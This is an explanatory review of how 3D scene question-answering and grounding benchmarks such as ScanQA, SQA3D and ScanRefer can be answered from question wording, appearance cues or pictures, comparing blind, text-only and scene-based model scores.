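# Shortcuts in 3D question-answering and vision-language benchmarks: when wording and appearance are enough to answer

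## What 3D scene benchmarks ask, and what counts as a shortcut

Benchmarks for 3D scene understanding test models on scanned rooms. A model receives a 3D scan of a room with a question or description in ordinary language, and must answer the question or pick out the object described. Researchers want such tests because a robot fetching a cup needs to know where things are, which a single photograph shows only in part. Because a model can reach many of the answers by a shortcut, a high score is often unreliable evidence that it understands the room's layout, though researchers tend to read it that way. A shortcut is a pattern that gives the right answer without requiring the ability the benchmark's designers set out to measure.

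### From a room to a test question

The main 3D benchmarks take their rooms from one collection, *ScanNet* (Dai, Chang and colleagues, 2017). To scan a space such as an office, someone walks around it with an iPad fitted with a depth sensor, recording colour video and, thirty times a second, a grid of distances to the surfaces in view. Software works out where the camera was at each frame, fuses the frames into one continuous surface, and rotates it so the floor is level. Crowd workers then label patches of the surface as objects, such as a desk or a chair. The first release held 1,513 scans of 707 spaces, made from about 2.5 million frames.

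A model rarely receives the whole surface of a scanned scene. *ScanRefer* (Chen, Chang and Nießner, 2019) represents each room with 40,000 randomly drawn points. This is a point cloud, a set of 3D points, usually coloured, that records the scene's surfaces. Each point in *ScanRefer* carries seven geometric values (its position, its height above the floor and the direction the surface faces) and 128 image features computed from the video frames. A model given a point cloud can therefore still rely mostly on colours and textures.

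*ScanQA* (Azuma, Miyanishi and colleagues, 2021) shows an office with three chairs, a blackboard and a desk with a monitor. "What color is the chair?" has no single answer there, but "What color is the office chair next to the desk with a monitor?" has one, which is green. To answer the second question as intended, a model must find the desk with the monitor, identify the chair beside it, and then name that chair's colour.

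The same room can also be used for grounding, which means finding the object that a description refers to. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Text-guided 3D Visual Grounding*, describe a task in which a system takes a point cloud and a sentence and outputs a bounding box, given by its centre and its size along each axis. Many systems work in two stages. A detector first proposes boxes around everything that looks like an object, and a second module then chooses the box that best fits the sentence.

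### The benchmarks

A language model generated ScanQA's questions from ScanRefer's object descriptions. Simple rules removed some of the bad ones, and at least three crowd workers rated each remaining question as valid, too easy, unanswerable or unclear. If two or more raters found a question valid, it went to another worker, who could rewrite it and answered it while looking at the scan. Azuma and colleagues tried to drop questions that common sense alone would answer. They also required models to put boxes around the objects a question concerns, so that a model could not rely on the wording without examining the scene. This safeguard is limited because a wrong box does not lower the exact-match score, which depends only on the words of the answer.

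Every question in *SQA3D* (Ma, Yong and colleagues, 2022) is situated, meaning that it is asked from a stated position and facing direction in the scene. Workers placed a virtual figure in a room, described its situation in a sentence such as "Sitting at the edge of the bed and facing the couch", and then wrote questions for that spot. What lies to the figure's right changes when the figure turns, so the model has to work out the view from the description. The team penalised workers whose questions ignored the situation, such as how many chairs the room holds, and made over-common answers less frequent. Amateur human testers scored 90.06% and the best model of the time scored 47.20%. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do 3D Large Language Models Really Understand 3D Spatial Relationships?*, call SQA3D the most widely used benchmark of its kind and report recent scores of over 50%.

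Among the grounding benchmarks, ScanRefer has the longest descriptions. Workers had to write at least two full sentences on an object's appearance and its position relative to other things. Trained students then tried to find the object from the text, and the team threw out 2,823 descriptions that failed this check. Predictions are scored by intersection over union, the volume shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total volume they cover, with thresholds of 0.25 and 0.5. Two equal boxes that overlap by half score one third, which passes only the 0.25 threshold. Of the descriptions, 98.7% use spatial language and 74.7% mention colour. Most therefore contain both, and a model may be able to find some objects by matching the colour and ignoring the location.

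Achlioptas, Abdelreheem and colleagues took more care over this in *ReferIt3D*. Their Nr3D sentences come from a two-player game in which a speaker describes one object and a listener has to pick it out from others of the same class in the same room. Every room holds at least one such distractor, so knowing that the target is an armchair, for example, is never enough to identify it. Listeners chose correctly 92.2% of the time. The companion dataset, Sr3D, fills a template with a target, a spatial relation and a reference object, as in "the desk that is closest to the door", and leaves out colour and shape. In both datasets, the model receives the room already divided into objects and only has to choose one, and its choice is scored as right or wrong.

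Comparisons across papers need some care because the definition of a hard case and the size of Nr3D both vary. Achlioptas and colleagues call a case hard if it has more than two distractors. *Language Conditioned Spatial Relation Reasoning for 3D Object Grounding* (2022) sets the threshold at more than one, and uses a smaller version of Nr3D with 37,842 sentences.

| Benchmark | Source | Rooms | Size | Origin of the wording | Scoring |
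|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScanQA | Azuma and colleagues | 800 | 41,363 questions | Language model, then crowd workers | Exact match, plus word-overlap measures |
| SQA3D | Ma and colleagues | 650 | About 33,400 questions | Crowd workers | Exact match over 706 candidate answers |
| ScanRefer | Chen and colleagues | 800 | 51,583 descriptions | Crowd workers | Box overlap above 0.25 or 0.5 |
| Nr3D | Achlioptas and colleagues | 707 | 41,503 descriptions | Two-player game | Right or wrong object |
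| Sr3D | Achlioptas and colleagues | 707 | 83,572 descriptions | Template | Right or wrong object |

*Benchmark Designers Should “Train on the Test Set”* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines two other benchmarks, which test spatial understanding from ordinary images or video. CV-Bench has questions about images, including some about depth and the relative positions of objects. VSI-Bench has questions about videos of indoor scenes, such as how many objects of a kind there are, how large the room is, or in what order things came into view.

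### Scores and the baselines to set them against

Exact match (EM) is the share of answers identical to a reference answer. It suited early systems that chose from a fixed list, but it is too strict for models that write their own answers. *An Embodied Generalist Agent in 3D World* (2023) introduced LEO, a 3D-LLM, meaning a language model that also receives a representation of a 3D scene. The paper gives the example of a towel question with the reference answer "left side of towel", where EM counts "left" as wrong. It also proposes a refined exact match (EM-R) that accepts near-identical wording. EM-R deletes all spaces from the model's answer and the reference answer, then marks the model's answer correct if either contains the other, so "brown" passes for "dark brown" and "4 chairs" for "4".

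The choice of rule matters much more on ScanQA than on SQA3D. Under the refined rule, LEO's score rises from 24.5% to 47.6% on ScanQA, but only from 50.0% to 52.4% on SQA3D. This is probably mostly because ScanQA's reference answers are free phrases, while SQA3D's come from a list of common ones. Other teams use their own rules. *GPT4Scene* (2025), which describes a system that works from video frames and an overhead picture, strips plurals, needless adjectives, spaces and capitals before comparing answers, so "White board." becomes "whiteboard". A ScanQA score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule produced it. As the published code stands, the refined rule would also accept "14" for "4". It favors vague answers too, because a common word like "brown" appears in many longer reference answers.

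A score also needs baselines for comparison. The chance baseline is the score expected from random guessing, and the majority baseline is the score from always giving the most frequent answer for each type of question. A third baseline is the score of a blind model, which answers from the text of the question alone, with no image, video or 3D input.

Suppose a test has ten questions. Six ask about colours, with the reference answers brown, brown, brown, dark brown, white and black, and four ask for a number, with the answers 2, 2, 3 and 4. Always answering "brown" to the colour questions and "2" to the others gets five right under EM and six under EM-R. A blind model might give the same answers except for "white" on the fifth question, which mentions a whiteboard, and so get seven under EM-R. If a model with visual input gets eight, it scores 80%, but its vision-blind gap (accuracy with visual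 input minus accuracy without it) is only ten points. Random guessing would score lower than any of these. With SQA3D's 706 candidate answers, a random pick is right about once in 700 tries, so beating chance there proves almost nothing.

The majority baseline can be well above chance on real benchmarks. Brown and colleagues report that the majority answer scores 43.1% on CV-Bench, where chance is 33.3%, and 34.0% on VSI-Bench.

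An off-the-shelf blind model can draw on general knowledge of the world but has little information about the particular benchmark. Blind fine-tuning, which means training a model on questions and answers with all scene input removed, also teaches it which answers are typical in that benchmark. A prompt can supply some of this information too. *SpatialPrompting* (2025) gives an off-the-shelf model selected video frames of a room, and its printed prompt lists sample ScanQA answers by the opening words of the question, such as white, brown and black for "What color" and chair, table and trash can for "What is". The lists show how short the answers should be, but they also provide likely guesses. Blind fine-tuning is the more demanding comparison for a 3D-LLM trained on the same benchmark, and recent 3D-LLMs do poorly in that comparison on SQA3D, where Ma and colleagues found in 2026 that text-only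 models could match or beat them.

### Language priors and appearance cues

A language prior is what a model can infer about the answer from a question's wording, its options or typical answers, without seeing the scene. Ma and colleagues give the example "What is the black rectangular object on the wall?" In an indoor scene the answer is almost always a TV, so a model can usually answer correctly without using the scene. They also mention two less obvious priors. People who write questions tend to pick objects that catch the eye, and furniture tends to be arranged in standard ways. Balancing how often each answer occurs does not remove these patterns.

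With an appearance cue, the model does look at the scene, but it uses an object's category, colour, look or position in a picture instead of its position in 3D space. The simplest cue is category. Chen and colleagues point out that if a room has only one refrigerator, the word "refrigerator" is enough to identify it. To measure this effect, they picked at random among the ground-truth boxes of the right category. This was always correct when the object was the only one of its category, as in about a fifth of their validation descriptions, and correct about 18% of the time otherwise. Colour can also be enough to identify an object, for example when only one of several chairs is green.

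Position in a picture is a subtler cue. In a photograph taken from standing height, things on the floor that are further away usually appear higher up in the frame. A model that ranks distance by height in the picture will often be right without any sense of depth, but it will wrongly rank a lamp that hangs close to the camera as far away. A single view can also be enough to answer a question about one desk and what lies on it, so the model doesn't need to combine views into a room.

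Testing a model without the scene reveals a language prior but not a reliance on appearance cues, because a model that relies on colour or category also fails without the picture. A large gap between accuracy with and without the scene therefore shows that the model uses visual input, but not whether it uses the room's geometry.

### Does knowledge of the world count as a shortcut?

Brown and colleagues define a shortcut by its effect, regardless of its origin. They count a pattern as an exploitable shortcut if and only if it makes the visual input redundant for a task meant to measure visual understanding. Their example is a question about the height of the refrigerator in an image. Most refrigerators are about 150 to 180 cm tall, so a model that always answers 165 cm without looking at the image will be within 10% of the correct height for any refrigerator in that range. Knowledge of typical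 refrigerator heights is true and useful, but it keeps the question from measuring visual understanding.

They find statistical patterns less clear-cut. Suppose "lamp" is the right answer suspiciously often in questions about which of two things is closer to the desk. Lamps do stand near desks, so the pattern may be worth learning, or it may be an accident of how the scenes were sampled. Under the definition, it is a shortcut either way.

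The definition treats visual input as a whole, so it fits language priors well but appearance cues poorly. For example, a model that finds the only refrigerator in a room by its appearance has used visual input. For a 3D benchmark, the definition extends naturally to any pattern that makes the room's 3D layout unnecessary for answering, even if the model uses images.

Knowing typical sizes and layouts is arguably part of understanding a room. Ma and colleagues come close to saying this in the SQA3D paper, where they list commonsense understanding among the abilities their questions examine. There is also a good statistical case for using such knowledge. Suppose a robot's sensor measures a refrigerator's height as 190 cm, give or take 20, while from experience the robot would expect 165 cm, give or take 10. Two independent estimates are normally combined by weighting each by the inverse of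 its squared error, which gives 170 cm. Relying on the sensor alone would produce larger errors on average. But the combined estimate is only 5 cm from the one a blind model would give, so a test made up of ordinary refrigerators will hardly distinguish the robot from the blind model.

The two views imply different benchmark designs. If Brown and colleagues are right, the designer should remove or rewrite the refrigerator question, or find refrigerators of unusual height. The score then measures perception better but is a worse guide to how a model would perform in an ordinary kitchen, where its expectations are mostly correct. If typical knowledge is part of competence, the question can stay, because real kitchens contain the same regularities. The score then measures usefulness in typical rooms, and readers need the blind score beside it to see how much the scene contributed. Only under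 this second view must the designer also separate patterns that exist in the world from those introduced by sampling, so that only the former are kept. This can seldom be done from the test questions alone.

The designers' choices favour the stricter view for 3D question-answering benchmarks. Azuma and colleagues tried to discard questions that common sense could answer, and the SQA3D team removed or rewrote questions that did not require looking at the scene. Both teams wanted models to use world knowledge to interpret the room. A question that this knowledge can answer without the room fails their standard as well as Brown and colleagues'.

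## How well models answer 3D questions without the scene

The simplest way to check how much of a 3D benchmark models can guess is to withhold the scene and count the correct answers. On SQA3D, language models trained on text alone now score about 50%, only a few points below many models that receive the scene. On ScanQA, the reported gap between answering with and without the scene ranges from zero to about 14 points, depending on the model and how researchers removed the scene.

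### Text-only baselines in embodied question answering

Researchers were running this check before ScanQA and SQA3D existed. In embodied question answering, a simulated agent starts at a random place in a house, receives a question such as "What color is the car?", and must walk to the car before answering. *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues, 2018) tested methods that answer without moving or looking. The simplest finds the same question in the training set and returns its most common answer there. It nearly always finds a match because the questions come from templates. Although the test houses are new, only 6 of the 933 test questions are missing from the training set. The method got 48.45% right, against 17.15% for a majority baseline.

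*Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (Wu, Jiang and Yang, 2019) reports that a linear classifier trained on the average of the question's word vectors scored 50.34%. The best navigating agent of the time beat the classifier when it started ten steps from the object, scoring 53.58%, but did worse than the classifier when it started fifty steps away, scoring 44.32%.

The dataset's designers had tried to prevent this. They computed the normalised entropy of each question's answers, which is 1 when all the answers are equally common and 0 when one answer is always right, and dropped questions below 0.5. That threshold is lenient, because a question with two possible answers passes even if one of them is right 88% of the time.

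Wu and colleagues proposed judging agents by both their answers and how much closer they get to the object. Starting about 11 metres away, their agent ended 2.36 metres closer and answered 47.29% of questions correctly. The blind classifier answers more questions correctly but gets no closer to the object. Measuring distance can therefore identify a model that answers without using the scene, but it can't show that an agent that moved closer based its answer on what it saw. Wu and colleagues give an example of an earlier agent that answered correctly while still far from its target.

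In *Shifting the Baseline* (2018), Thomason, Gordon and Bisk tested question answering separately from navigation by giving the model the last images along the correct path. They then trained the same network with either the images or the question replaced by zeros. In new houses the full model scored 64.0%, the text-only version 48.8% and the image-only version 44.2%. Images thus added about 15 points when the agent stood in the right place, which suggests that poor navigation explains much of the earlier agents' weakness. The image-only version can answer many questions without reading them because the last images usually show the object in question, and its colour or the type of room is often the answer.

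Thomason and colleagues ran the same test on IQUAD V1, a benchmark with randomly generated room configurations. The text-only model scored 41.7%, the same as the majority baseline, while the full model scored 88.3%. High blind scores are therefore avoidable in this kind of task.

*OpenEQA* (Majumdar, Ajay and colleagues, 2024) tests off-the-shelf models on 1,636 questions that people wrote after watching tours of real buildings. A language model grades each answer from 1 to 5, and the team rescales the average so that all 1s give 0% and all 5s give 100%. Partly right answers earn credit, so a score of 35% does not mean that 35% of the answers were correct. GPT-4V, which received video frames, scored 49.6%, and people scored 86.8%. Wizwand's leaderboard *Embodied Question Answering on OpenEQA v1 (test)* lists 35.5 for a blind language model on a version of the benchmark where people score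 85.1.

The frames helped mainly with recognising and locating objects. Majumdar and colleagues found that models with visual input often did no better than blind ones on questions that needed spatial understanding. Models have improved considerably since then, and Wizwand's *Embodied Question Answering on OpenEQA EM-EQA Episodes up to 32 frames* lists Gemini 3 Flash at 76.8. Measuring how much of that score comes from the frames would require a blind score for the same model.

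### Blind fine-tuning step by step

In their 2026 study of 3D-LLMs, Ma and colleagues compare blind fine-tuning with ordinary training. Each ordinary training example contains a text (the situation and the question), a 3D scene and a reference answer. The model processes the text and the scene and assigns a probability to each successive piece of the answer, and training adjusts its weights to raise those probabilities. For blind fine-tuning, the researchers keep the same model, questions, answers and training objective but leave out the scene, then test the model on text alone. SQA3D's test rooms do not appear in its training set, so the blind model cannot have memorised them. Its correct answers must come from general knowledge, patterns that hold across rooms, or luck.

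It is fairly easy to work out how well such a model could do at best. The training objective rewards it for matching the frequency with which each answer follows a given wording, and at test time it gives the most probable answer. If P(q) is the share of questions with wording q, and P(a|q) is how often a is the right answer to that wording, the highest accuracy possible without the scene is

A = Σ P(q) × max P(a|q),

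where the sum runs over wordings and the maximum over answers. Suppose half the questions in a test are yes/no questions to which "yes" is right 65% of the time. The other half ask which object stands somewhere, and the best guess from the wording is right 35% of the time. A perfect guesser then scores 50%. This is why balancing the answers over the whole test can help so little: what counts is how predictable the answer is once the wording is known.

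### SQA3D

SQA3D (Ma et al., 2022) introduced the benchmark and reported a text-only result for it. A model trained on the situation description and the question, without any scene, scored 43.65%, against 47.20% for the paper's best 3D model. The gap depends heavily on how the question begins.

| First word of the question | Text only (%) | Best 3D model (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 26.75 | 33.48 | 6.73 |
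| Which | 37.89 | 43.02 | 5.13 |
| Is | 63.34 | 66.10 | 2.76 |
| Can | 69.53 | 69.53 | 0 |
| How | 43.44 | 42.37 | −1.07 |
| Other | 43.41 | 46.40 | 2.99 |
| All questions | 43.65 | 47.20 | 3.55 |

Most questions starting with "Is" or "Can" have only two possible answers, so guessing works well. Most "How" questions ask for a count. The team suspects that rooms usually hold only a few objects of any one kind, and that the kind of object indicates roughly how many there are, so a guess from the wording can beat a model that uses the scene but counts badly. Two other systems, one using an overhead picture and the other using video, scored 43.42% and 43.31% respectively, slightly below the text-only model.

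Stronger language models have since raised the text-only score. In *Unveiling the Mist over 3D Vision-Language Understanding*, Huang, Jia and colleagues (2025) tuned four of them on SQA3D's text with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. OPT-1.3B reached 43.9%, Gemma2-2B 48.8%, Vicuna-7B 49.4% and LLaMA3-3B 50.0%. LLaVA-3D, a leading model that also receives the scene, scored 55.6%. Between the 2022 paper and this one, the best text-only score rose by about 6 points and the best score with the scene by about 8. Much of the apparent progress on SQA3D may therefore reflect better language models rather than better use of 3D input.

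The 2026 study gives the closest comparison, because it tests each 3D-LLM against a blind version of the same model. Under refined exact match, LEO scored 52.2% with ordinary training and 50.6% with blind fine-tuning. Chat-Scene, a 3D-LLM that represents a room as a list of objects, scored 57.2% and 51.4%. The blind version of LEO also beat two models that receive the scene, Chat-3D v2 at 48.1% and a model named 3D-LLM at 49.6%. Text-only training can therefore match some 3D-LLMs, but not the best ones. GPT4Scene scored 63.3% in the same study, about 12 points above the better blind model.

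### ScanQA and MSR3D

Ma and colleagues found that LEO scored 33.0% on ScanQA after fine-tuning without the scene and 32.3% after ordinary training, so the scene seemed to add nothing. They report the same weakness on MSR3D, a newer benchmark of situated questions.

The ScanQA tie may partly reflect an unusually weak full model in the 2026 comparison. LEO scored 32.3% there, but its own paper reports 47.6% on ScanQA under refined exact match, about 15 points higher. The two figures may come from different test questions, training runs or scoring code. Even so, the blind score of 33.0% shows that a third of the questions can be guessed without the scene.

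That third is large compared with what people achieve. When Huang and colleagues had people answer a random sample of the questions again, the new answers matched the reference answers 62% of the time on ScanQA and 80% on SQA3D. Many ScanQA questions are ambiguous or have incomplete lists of accepted answers, so even a model that interpreted every room correctly would score well below 100%.

*SparseTalk* (Soselia, JaJa and Varshney, 2026) reports a much wider gap. Its system represents a room as tens of thousands of small 3D blobs, each carrying visual features, and passes up to 32,076 of these to a language model as tokens. It scored 38.52% on ScanQA with the scene and 24.61% without it. On MV-ScanQA, a related benchmark whose questions need evidence from several views, the scores were 44.52% and 28.77%. The score without the scene was therefore higher on MV-ScanQA, even though that benchmark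 should depend more on seeing the room. Asked for the colour of a bookshelf to the right of someone sitting in a tan leather chair, the model without the scene correctly answered brown, which is a good guess for any bookshelf.

*Evaluating Zero-Shot GPT-4V Performance on 3D Visual Question Answering Benchmarks* (Singh, Pavlakos and Stamoulis, 2024) reports an earlier test of GPT-4 on ScanQA, with no training on the benchmark. The first prompts contained the questions and a few sample answers, and a second test added written descriptions of the room.

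| Source | How the text-only model works | Scoring | Without the scene (%) | With the scene (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | GPT-4, no training on ScanQA | Exact match | 14.59 | 18.01 |
| Singh and colleagues | GPT-4, no training on ScanQA | Grade from a language model | 37.6 | 42.0 |
| Soselia and colleagues | Apparently trained with scenes, tested without them | Refined exact match | 24.61 | 38.52 |
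| Ma and colleagues | LEO, trained and tested without scenes | Refined exact match | 33.0 | 32.3 |

### Why the gap differs between studies

Training accounts for a large part of the difference. The blind model in *SparseTalk* appears to be the team's scene-trained model with the visual tokens removed only at test time. Such a model was never trained to answer without a scene, so the missing input may itself lower its score. In the 2026 study, Ma and colleagues removed the 3D input from the ordinary LEO at test time, and its SQA3D score fell from 52.2% to 43.3%. The blind-tuned LEO, which also receives no scene, scored 50.6%. Removing the scene only at test time therefore underestimated by about 7 points how well the model can score from the wording alone.

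With just eight visual tokens per room, the system in *SparseTalk* scored 33.88% on ScanQA, recovering two thirds of the 14-point gap between its scores with no scene and with the full scene. Eight tokens may convey the type of room and a few colours. They may also help simply by making the input resemble what the model was trained on, in which case part of the gap has little to do with information about the room.

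A text-only model can do much worse if it hasn't been trained on the benchmark. On 3D-VQA, another set of questions about ScanNet rooms, Singh and colleagues found that GPT-4 without the scene scored 26.27%, slightly below the majority baseline of 27.44%. They cite earlier work in which a small network trained on the questions alone scored 42.02%, and adding a 3D object detector raised this to only 42.98%. Testing only GPT-4 would therefore have understated how much the wording of 3D-VQA helps a model answer.

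On SQA3D, GPT-4o-mini without tuning answered only 112 of the 3,519 test questions correctly from the text alone. Always answering "yes" would probably do better, so the model may have declined to guess or phrased its answers in ways the scoring rule rejected. A low text-only score from an untuned model is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark is free of language priors.

The measured effect of removing scene information also depends on the metric. Blind GPT-4 scores 14.59% on ScanQA under exact match and 37.6 when a language model grades the answers, though its gap to the version with room descriptions changes only from 3.4 to 4.4 points. The gap changes more for LEO on SQA3D, where removing the 3D input at test time lowers the score by 17.0 points under exact match but 8.9 under the refined rule. About half of the exact-match loss thus comes from answers that the refined rule accepts,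 either because they contain the right words in a different form or because the rule is lenient.

The gap also depends on how well the model uses the scene when it has it. GPT-4V's free-form descriptions of the rooms lowered GPT-4's exact-match score on ScanQA to 10.05%, below its blind score. The score reached 18.01% only after Singh and colleagues gave GPT-4V a list of the objects in each room, taken from the benchmark's own annotations. A narrow gap can therefore mean either that the questions are guessable or that the model uses the scene poorly. The blind-tuned score alone measures the questions better, because it does not depend on the quality of the vision system.

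### What equal scores leave open

A full model may be using the scene even if it only ties with a blind model. Two models that each score 50% may be right on the same questions or on entirely different ones. If they are right on different ones, the full model might be using the scene well on hard questions and failing on easy ones that the blind model guesses correctly.

LEO's score of 52.2% on SQA3D corresponds to about 1,837 correct answers, and its blind version's 50.6% to about 1,781. From these totals alone, the number of questions that both get right could be anything from 99 to 1,781. If their successes were unrelated, it would be about 930. Ma and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 after setting aside the 112 questions that GPT-4o-mini had answered, so the true figure is probably between 1,200 and 1,350, assuming they used the same scoring rule. The two models succeed together more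 often than they would by chance, but one is right and the other wrong on something like 900 to 1,200 questions.

The 1.6-point difference between them is only 56 questions. With about a thousand disagreements, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large roughly one time in ten. Chat-Scene's gap of 5.8 points, or about 200 questions, is much too large for chance to explain.

Even the overlap does not show how the full model reached its answers. When asked about the black rectangular object on the wall, the blind model answers "TV" because that is the usual answer, while the full model may give the same answer because it has recognised the screen. Nor does a question that only the full model gets right prove that it used the scene, since two differently trained models that are both guessing will also disagree on some questions, and each will sometimes be right by luck. Comparing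 two blind-tuned models would show how much disagreement to expect from guessing alone.

The same problem affects scores that leave out guessable questions. Soselia and colleagues propose a score that counts only the questions their blind model misses, and Ma and colleagues build a new benchmark by removing questions that both a model and its blind version answer correctly. Both methods may discard some questions that the full model used the scene to answer.

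To find out which inputs the full model uses, researchers have to change them and see whether its answers change. The 2026 study did this with the ordinary LEO on SQA3D. Shuffling the 3D input lowered its score from 52.2% to 46.7%, so LEO uses the scene for at least some of its correct answers, even though the blind version scores nearly as well. Deleting the description of where the observer stands and faces lowered the score only to 51.7%, although every SQA3D question is supposed to depend on that description.

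## When pictures, object appearance or simple rules replace 3D geometry

LEO's score on SQA3D fell by about five points when Ma and colleagues shuffled its 3D input, so the model uses some information from the scene. That information might be the colour of the sofa or a list of the furniture rather than the layout of the room. Researchers have tried to distinguish these possibilities by removing the geometry while keeping some other information about the scene. They have disabled the part of a model that processes the 3D scan, given ordinary vision-language models pictures of the scan, and answered questions with simple rules about where things appear in an image. On several benchmarks, scores barely drop. This is good evidence that the questions do not need a 3D scan, but weaker evidence about how a given model finds its answers, because pictures and even written descriptions also contain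 geometric information.

### Disabling the 3D encoder

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Does Your 3D Encoder Really Work?*, experimented on LL3DA, a 3D-LLM that processes a room as a whole without first splitting it into objects. LL3DA samples 40,000 points from the scan, and a 3D encoder converts them into feature vectors. A second network, the Q-Former, uses learned queries that are the same for every room to condense these features into 32 tokens for the language model. The Q-Former can also process the text of the question.

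The team disabled the encoder either by starting it from random weights instead of its trained ones or by setting all its output features to zero. They scored the answers on ScanQA with CIDEr, which measures how much an answer's phrases overlap with those of the reference answers and gives rare phrases more weight. The normal and disabled versions all scored between 76.6 and 77.4. The score fell to 1.1 only when the team also removed the Q-Former's output.

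Random weights are the weaker of the two tests, because a random encoder still produces different features for different rooms, and the layers after it can learn to use them. *On the Efficacy of Self-Supervised Point Cloud Encoders* (2026) reports a parallel result for single objects. An encoder that started from random weights and trained with the rest of the model classified 52.5% of objects correctly, the same as one pre-trained encoder and 6.5 points below the best. A model can therefore use shape without a pre-trained encoder.

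Zeroing the features is different because nothing about the room then reaches the language model. The score still held up, so LL3DA can do equally well on ScanQA without the scene. The collapse to 1.1 does not contradict this, because the Q-Former's output had contained nothing about the room in the zeroed version either. The score probably collapsed because the language model lost either a signal about the question or the tokens it was trained to receive.

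Li and colleagues first suspected that the reason was that the encoder's features contain too little information about what the objects are. To check, they replaced the scan with a written description of the room, converted into vectors with CLIP, a model trained to match text with images. On 100 held-out rooms, CIDEr was 72.4 to 75.7 with descriptions and 76.3 to 77.6 with scans, depending on the training data. They concluded that poor features were not the main problem. The similar scores are hard to interpret, though, because a model that ignores its scene input would score about the same with either.

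Their second explanation fits the zeroing result better. The trained model gave ScanQA's most common answers far more often than those answers occur in the test set. Balancing the answers in the training data reduced this overuse but lowered CIDEr from 75.4 to 64.5. Repeating frequent answers evidently raises scores on ScanQA, so training does little to make the model learn from the scan. More data of the same sort barely changed CIDEr, which was 77.2 with 145,000 training examples and 77.3 with 661,000, while a larger language model raised it to 81.5.

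### Multiple-choice options that give the answer away

ScanQA's strict scoring might also hide real understanding, so Li and colleagues built ScanQA-Choice, a multiple-choice version. They sorted ScanQA's answers by type, such as colours, quantities and objects, and gave each question the most similar answers as wrong options. They then trained a model on the new format, replacing the Q-Former with a simpler connector that could not pick up the question's text.

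Accuracy rose to 89.8%, but a version with no 3D input scored 89.6%. Language model size mattered far more. In a related set of runs, accuracy rose from 35.6% with 125 million parameters to 88.2% with 1.5 billion. To find out where the correct answers came from, the team removed parts of the prompt one at a time.

| What the model received | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Instructions, question, four options and 3D input | 89.79 |
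| The same without 3D input | 89.6 |
| No instructions | 89.75 |
| No instructions, option C deleted | 76.62 |
| No instructions, options B and C deleted | 75.72 |
| No instructions, no options (ordinary ScanQA) | 18.56 |

The paper's labels are slightly inconsistent. The last step is labelled as deleting A, B and C while D is correct, which would leave only the right answer. It is also labelled as equivalent to ordinary ScanQA, which has no options, and a score of 18.56% makes sense only if the step has no options.

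The middle rows are the most informative. Accuracy fell by 13 points at the first deletion, even though deleting a wrong option makes guessing easier (chance is 25% with four options, 33% with three and 50% with two). If the deleted options were wrong ones, as the paper says, they must have helped the model identify the right one.

The way the team chose the options may explain this. Suppose the right answer is "brown" and the wrong options are "dark brown", "light brown" and "brown and white". Someone who has never seen the room can pick "brown" because the other options all resemble it. With fewer options, the pattern is harder to spot. Li and colleagues instead attribute the result to links between questions and answers that the model memorised in training. Adding options unrelated to the question changed little, which perhaps favours their account, and both effects may be at work. Either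 way, converting an open question to multiple choice can add a shortcut.

### Pictures in place of point clouds

In *Revisiting 3D LLM Benchmarks*, Jin, He and Yang (2025) tested whether a model with no 3D input could compete with 3D-LLMs, rather than removing an encoder from one 3D-LLM design. They rendered point clouds as images from a chosen viewpoint and gave these to GPT-4o or Qwen2-VL with a few sample questions and answers. They call it "2D-cheating" when a model succeeds this way.

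Using pictures instead of 3D data worked well for single objects. On 3D MM-Vet, a benchmark of questions about objects, GPT-4o scored 58.1 from one picture, compared with 43.2 for ShapeLLM-13B, the best 3D model in the comparison. On a captioning benchmark, GPT-4o beat the best 3D model by 1.3 to 4 points, depending on the measure. Much of this is due to the kind of questions used. One object in 3D MM-Vet is a board of sushi, and the questions ask what it is, what the cuisine's culture is like and how many pieces there would be if someone added two. Another question is spatial, asking whether the white or the black sushi is closer to the chopsticks, but a single photograph is enough to answer it.

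Whole rooms were harder for the picture-based models. Given one overhead picture, Qwen2-VL scored 51.2 CIDEr on ScanQA and GPT-4o scored 47.2, compared with 64.9 for the original ScanQA model and 101.4 for LEO. On SQA3D, the two picture-based models answered 42.2% and 44.8% of questions correctly, compared with 52.6% for the best 3D model. Without training on SQA3D, they did about as well as the text-only model in the original SQA3D paper, which was trained on it.

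The choice of viewpoint made a large difference. When the team combined four side views into one image, Qwen2-VL's ScanQA score rose only from 51.2 to 54.0. They then chose the best single view for each question by sampling 20 answers per view and keeping the view with the highest average score. This raised CIDEr to 68.4 with four candidate views and 71.2 with five, above the original ScanQA model but still well below LEO. The combined image had contained the same four views, so Jin and colleagues conclude that the model struggles to form a unified understanding of the room. But each view took up only part of the combined image, so lost detail may explain some of the difference.

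The best-view score is an upper limit because finding the view required the reference answers. Averaging removes most of the luck within a view, but a view that consistently leads the model to guess "brown" will still win whenever brown is correct, even if the object is out of sight. The team also tried a more realistic method, choosing the view that best covered the objects in the question, but it scored much lower. Sometimes other furniture blocked the object, and sometimes the reference answer fitted only one of several good views. They also found that many questions rely on common sense, so a clear view could lower the score by leading the model away from the usual answer.

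Jin and colleagues' comparison does not establish their claim that the tasks where picture-based models lag are the ones that need 3D ability. The 3D models had trained on these benchmarks or similar tasks and had learned how the answers are phrased, which strongly affects CIDEr scores, while the picture-based models had seen only a few examples. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a rendered point cloud is a poorer picture than a photograph. When the picture-based model is also trained, the 3D models can lose their lead. In Ma and colleagues' 2026 comparison on SQA3D, the picture-based GPT4Scene beat Chat-Scene by about six points.

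The winning models may still have used geometry. An overhead picture of a room is nearly a floor plan, so a model can use it to tell which chair is left of the desk and roughly how far apart the two are. Ordinary photographs also convey depth through perspective, familiar sizes and objects that block others, and several photographs together show positions more reliably. Success from pictures therefore shows that a benchmark doesn't require a point cloud, but it doesn't show that spatial understanding is unnecessary.

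Some models improve when they extract this geometry explicitly. *3D-Aware VLMs with Implicit and Explicit Geometries* (2026) tried three networks that estimate 3D structure from pictures, and each improved on the same baseline model. The resulting system is competitive with methods that receive 3D scenes. *VLM-3R* (2025) gives stronger evidence that a model uses its geometric input. On VSI-Bench, the benchmark of questions about indoor videos, its fine-tuned base model scored 63.7 on estimating room size. Adding a geometry network that supplies distances in real units raised the score to 67.1, while adding one that relies more on relative scale lowered it to 54.0.

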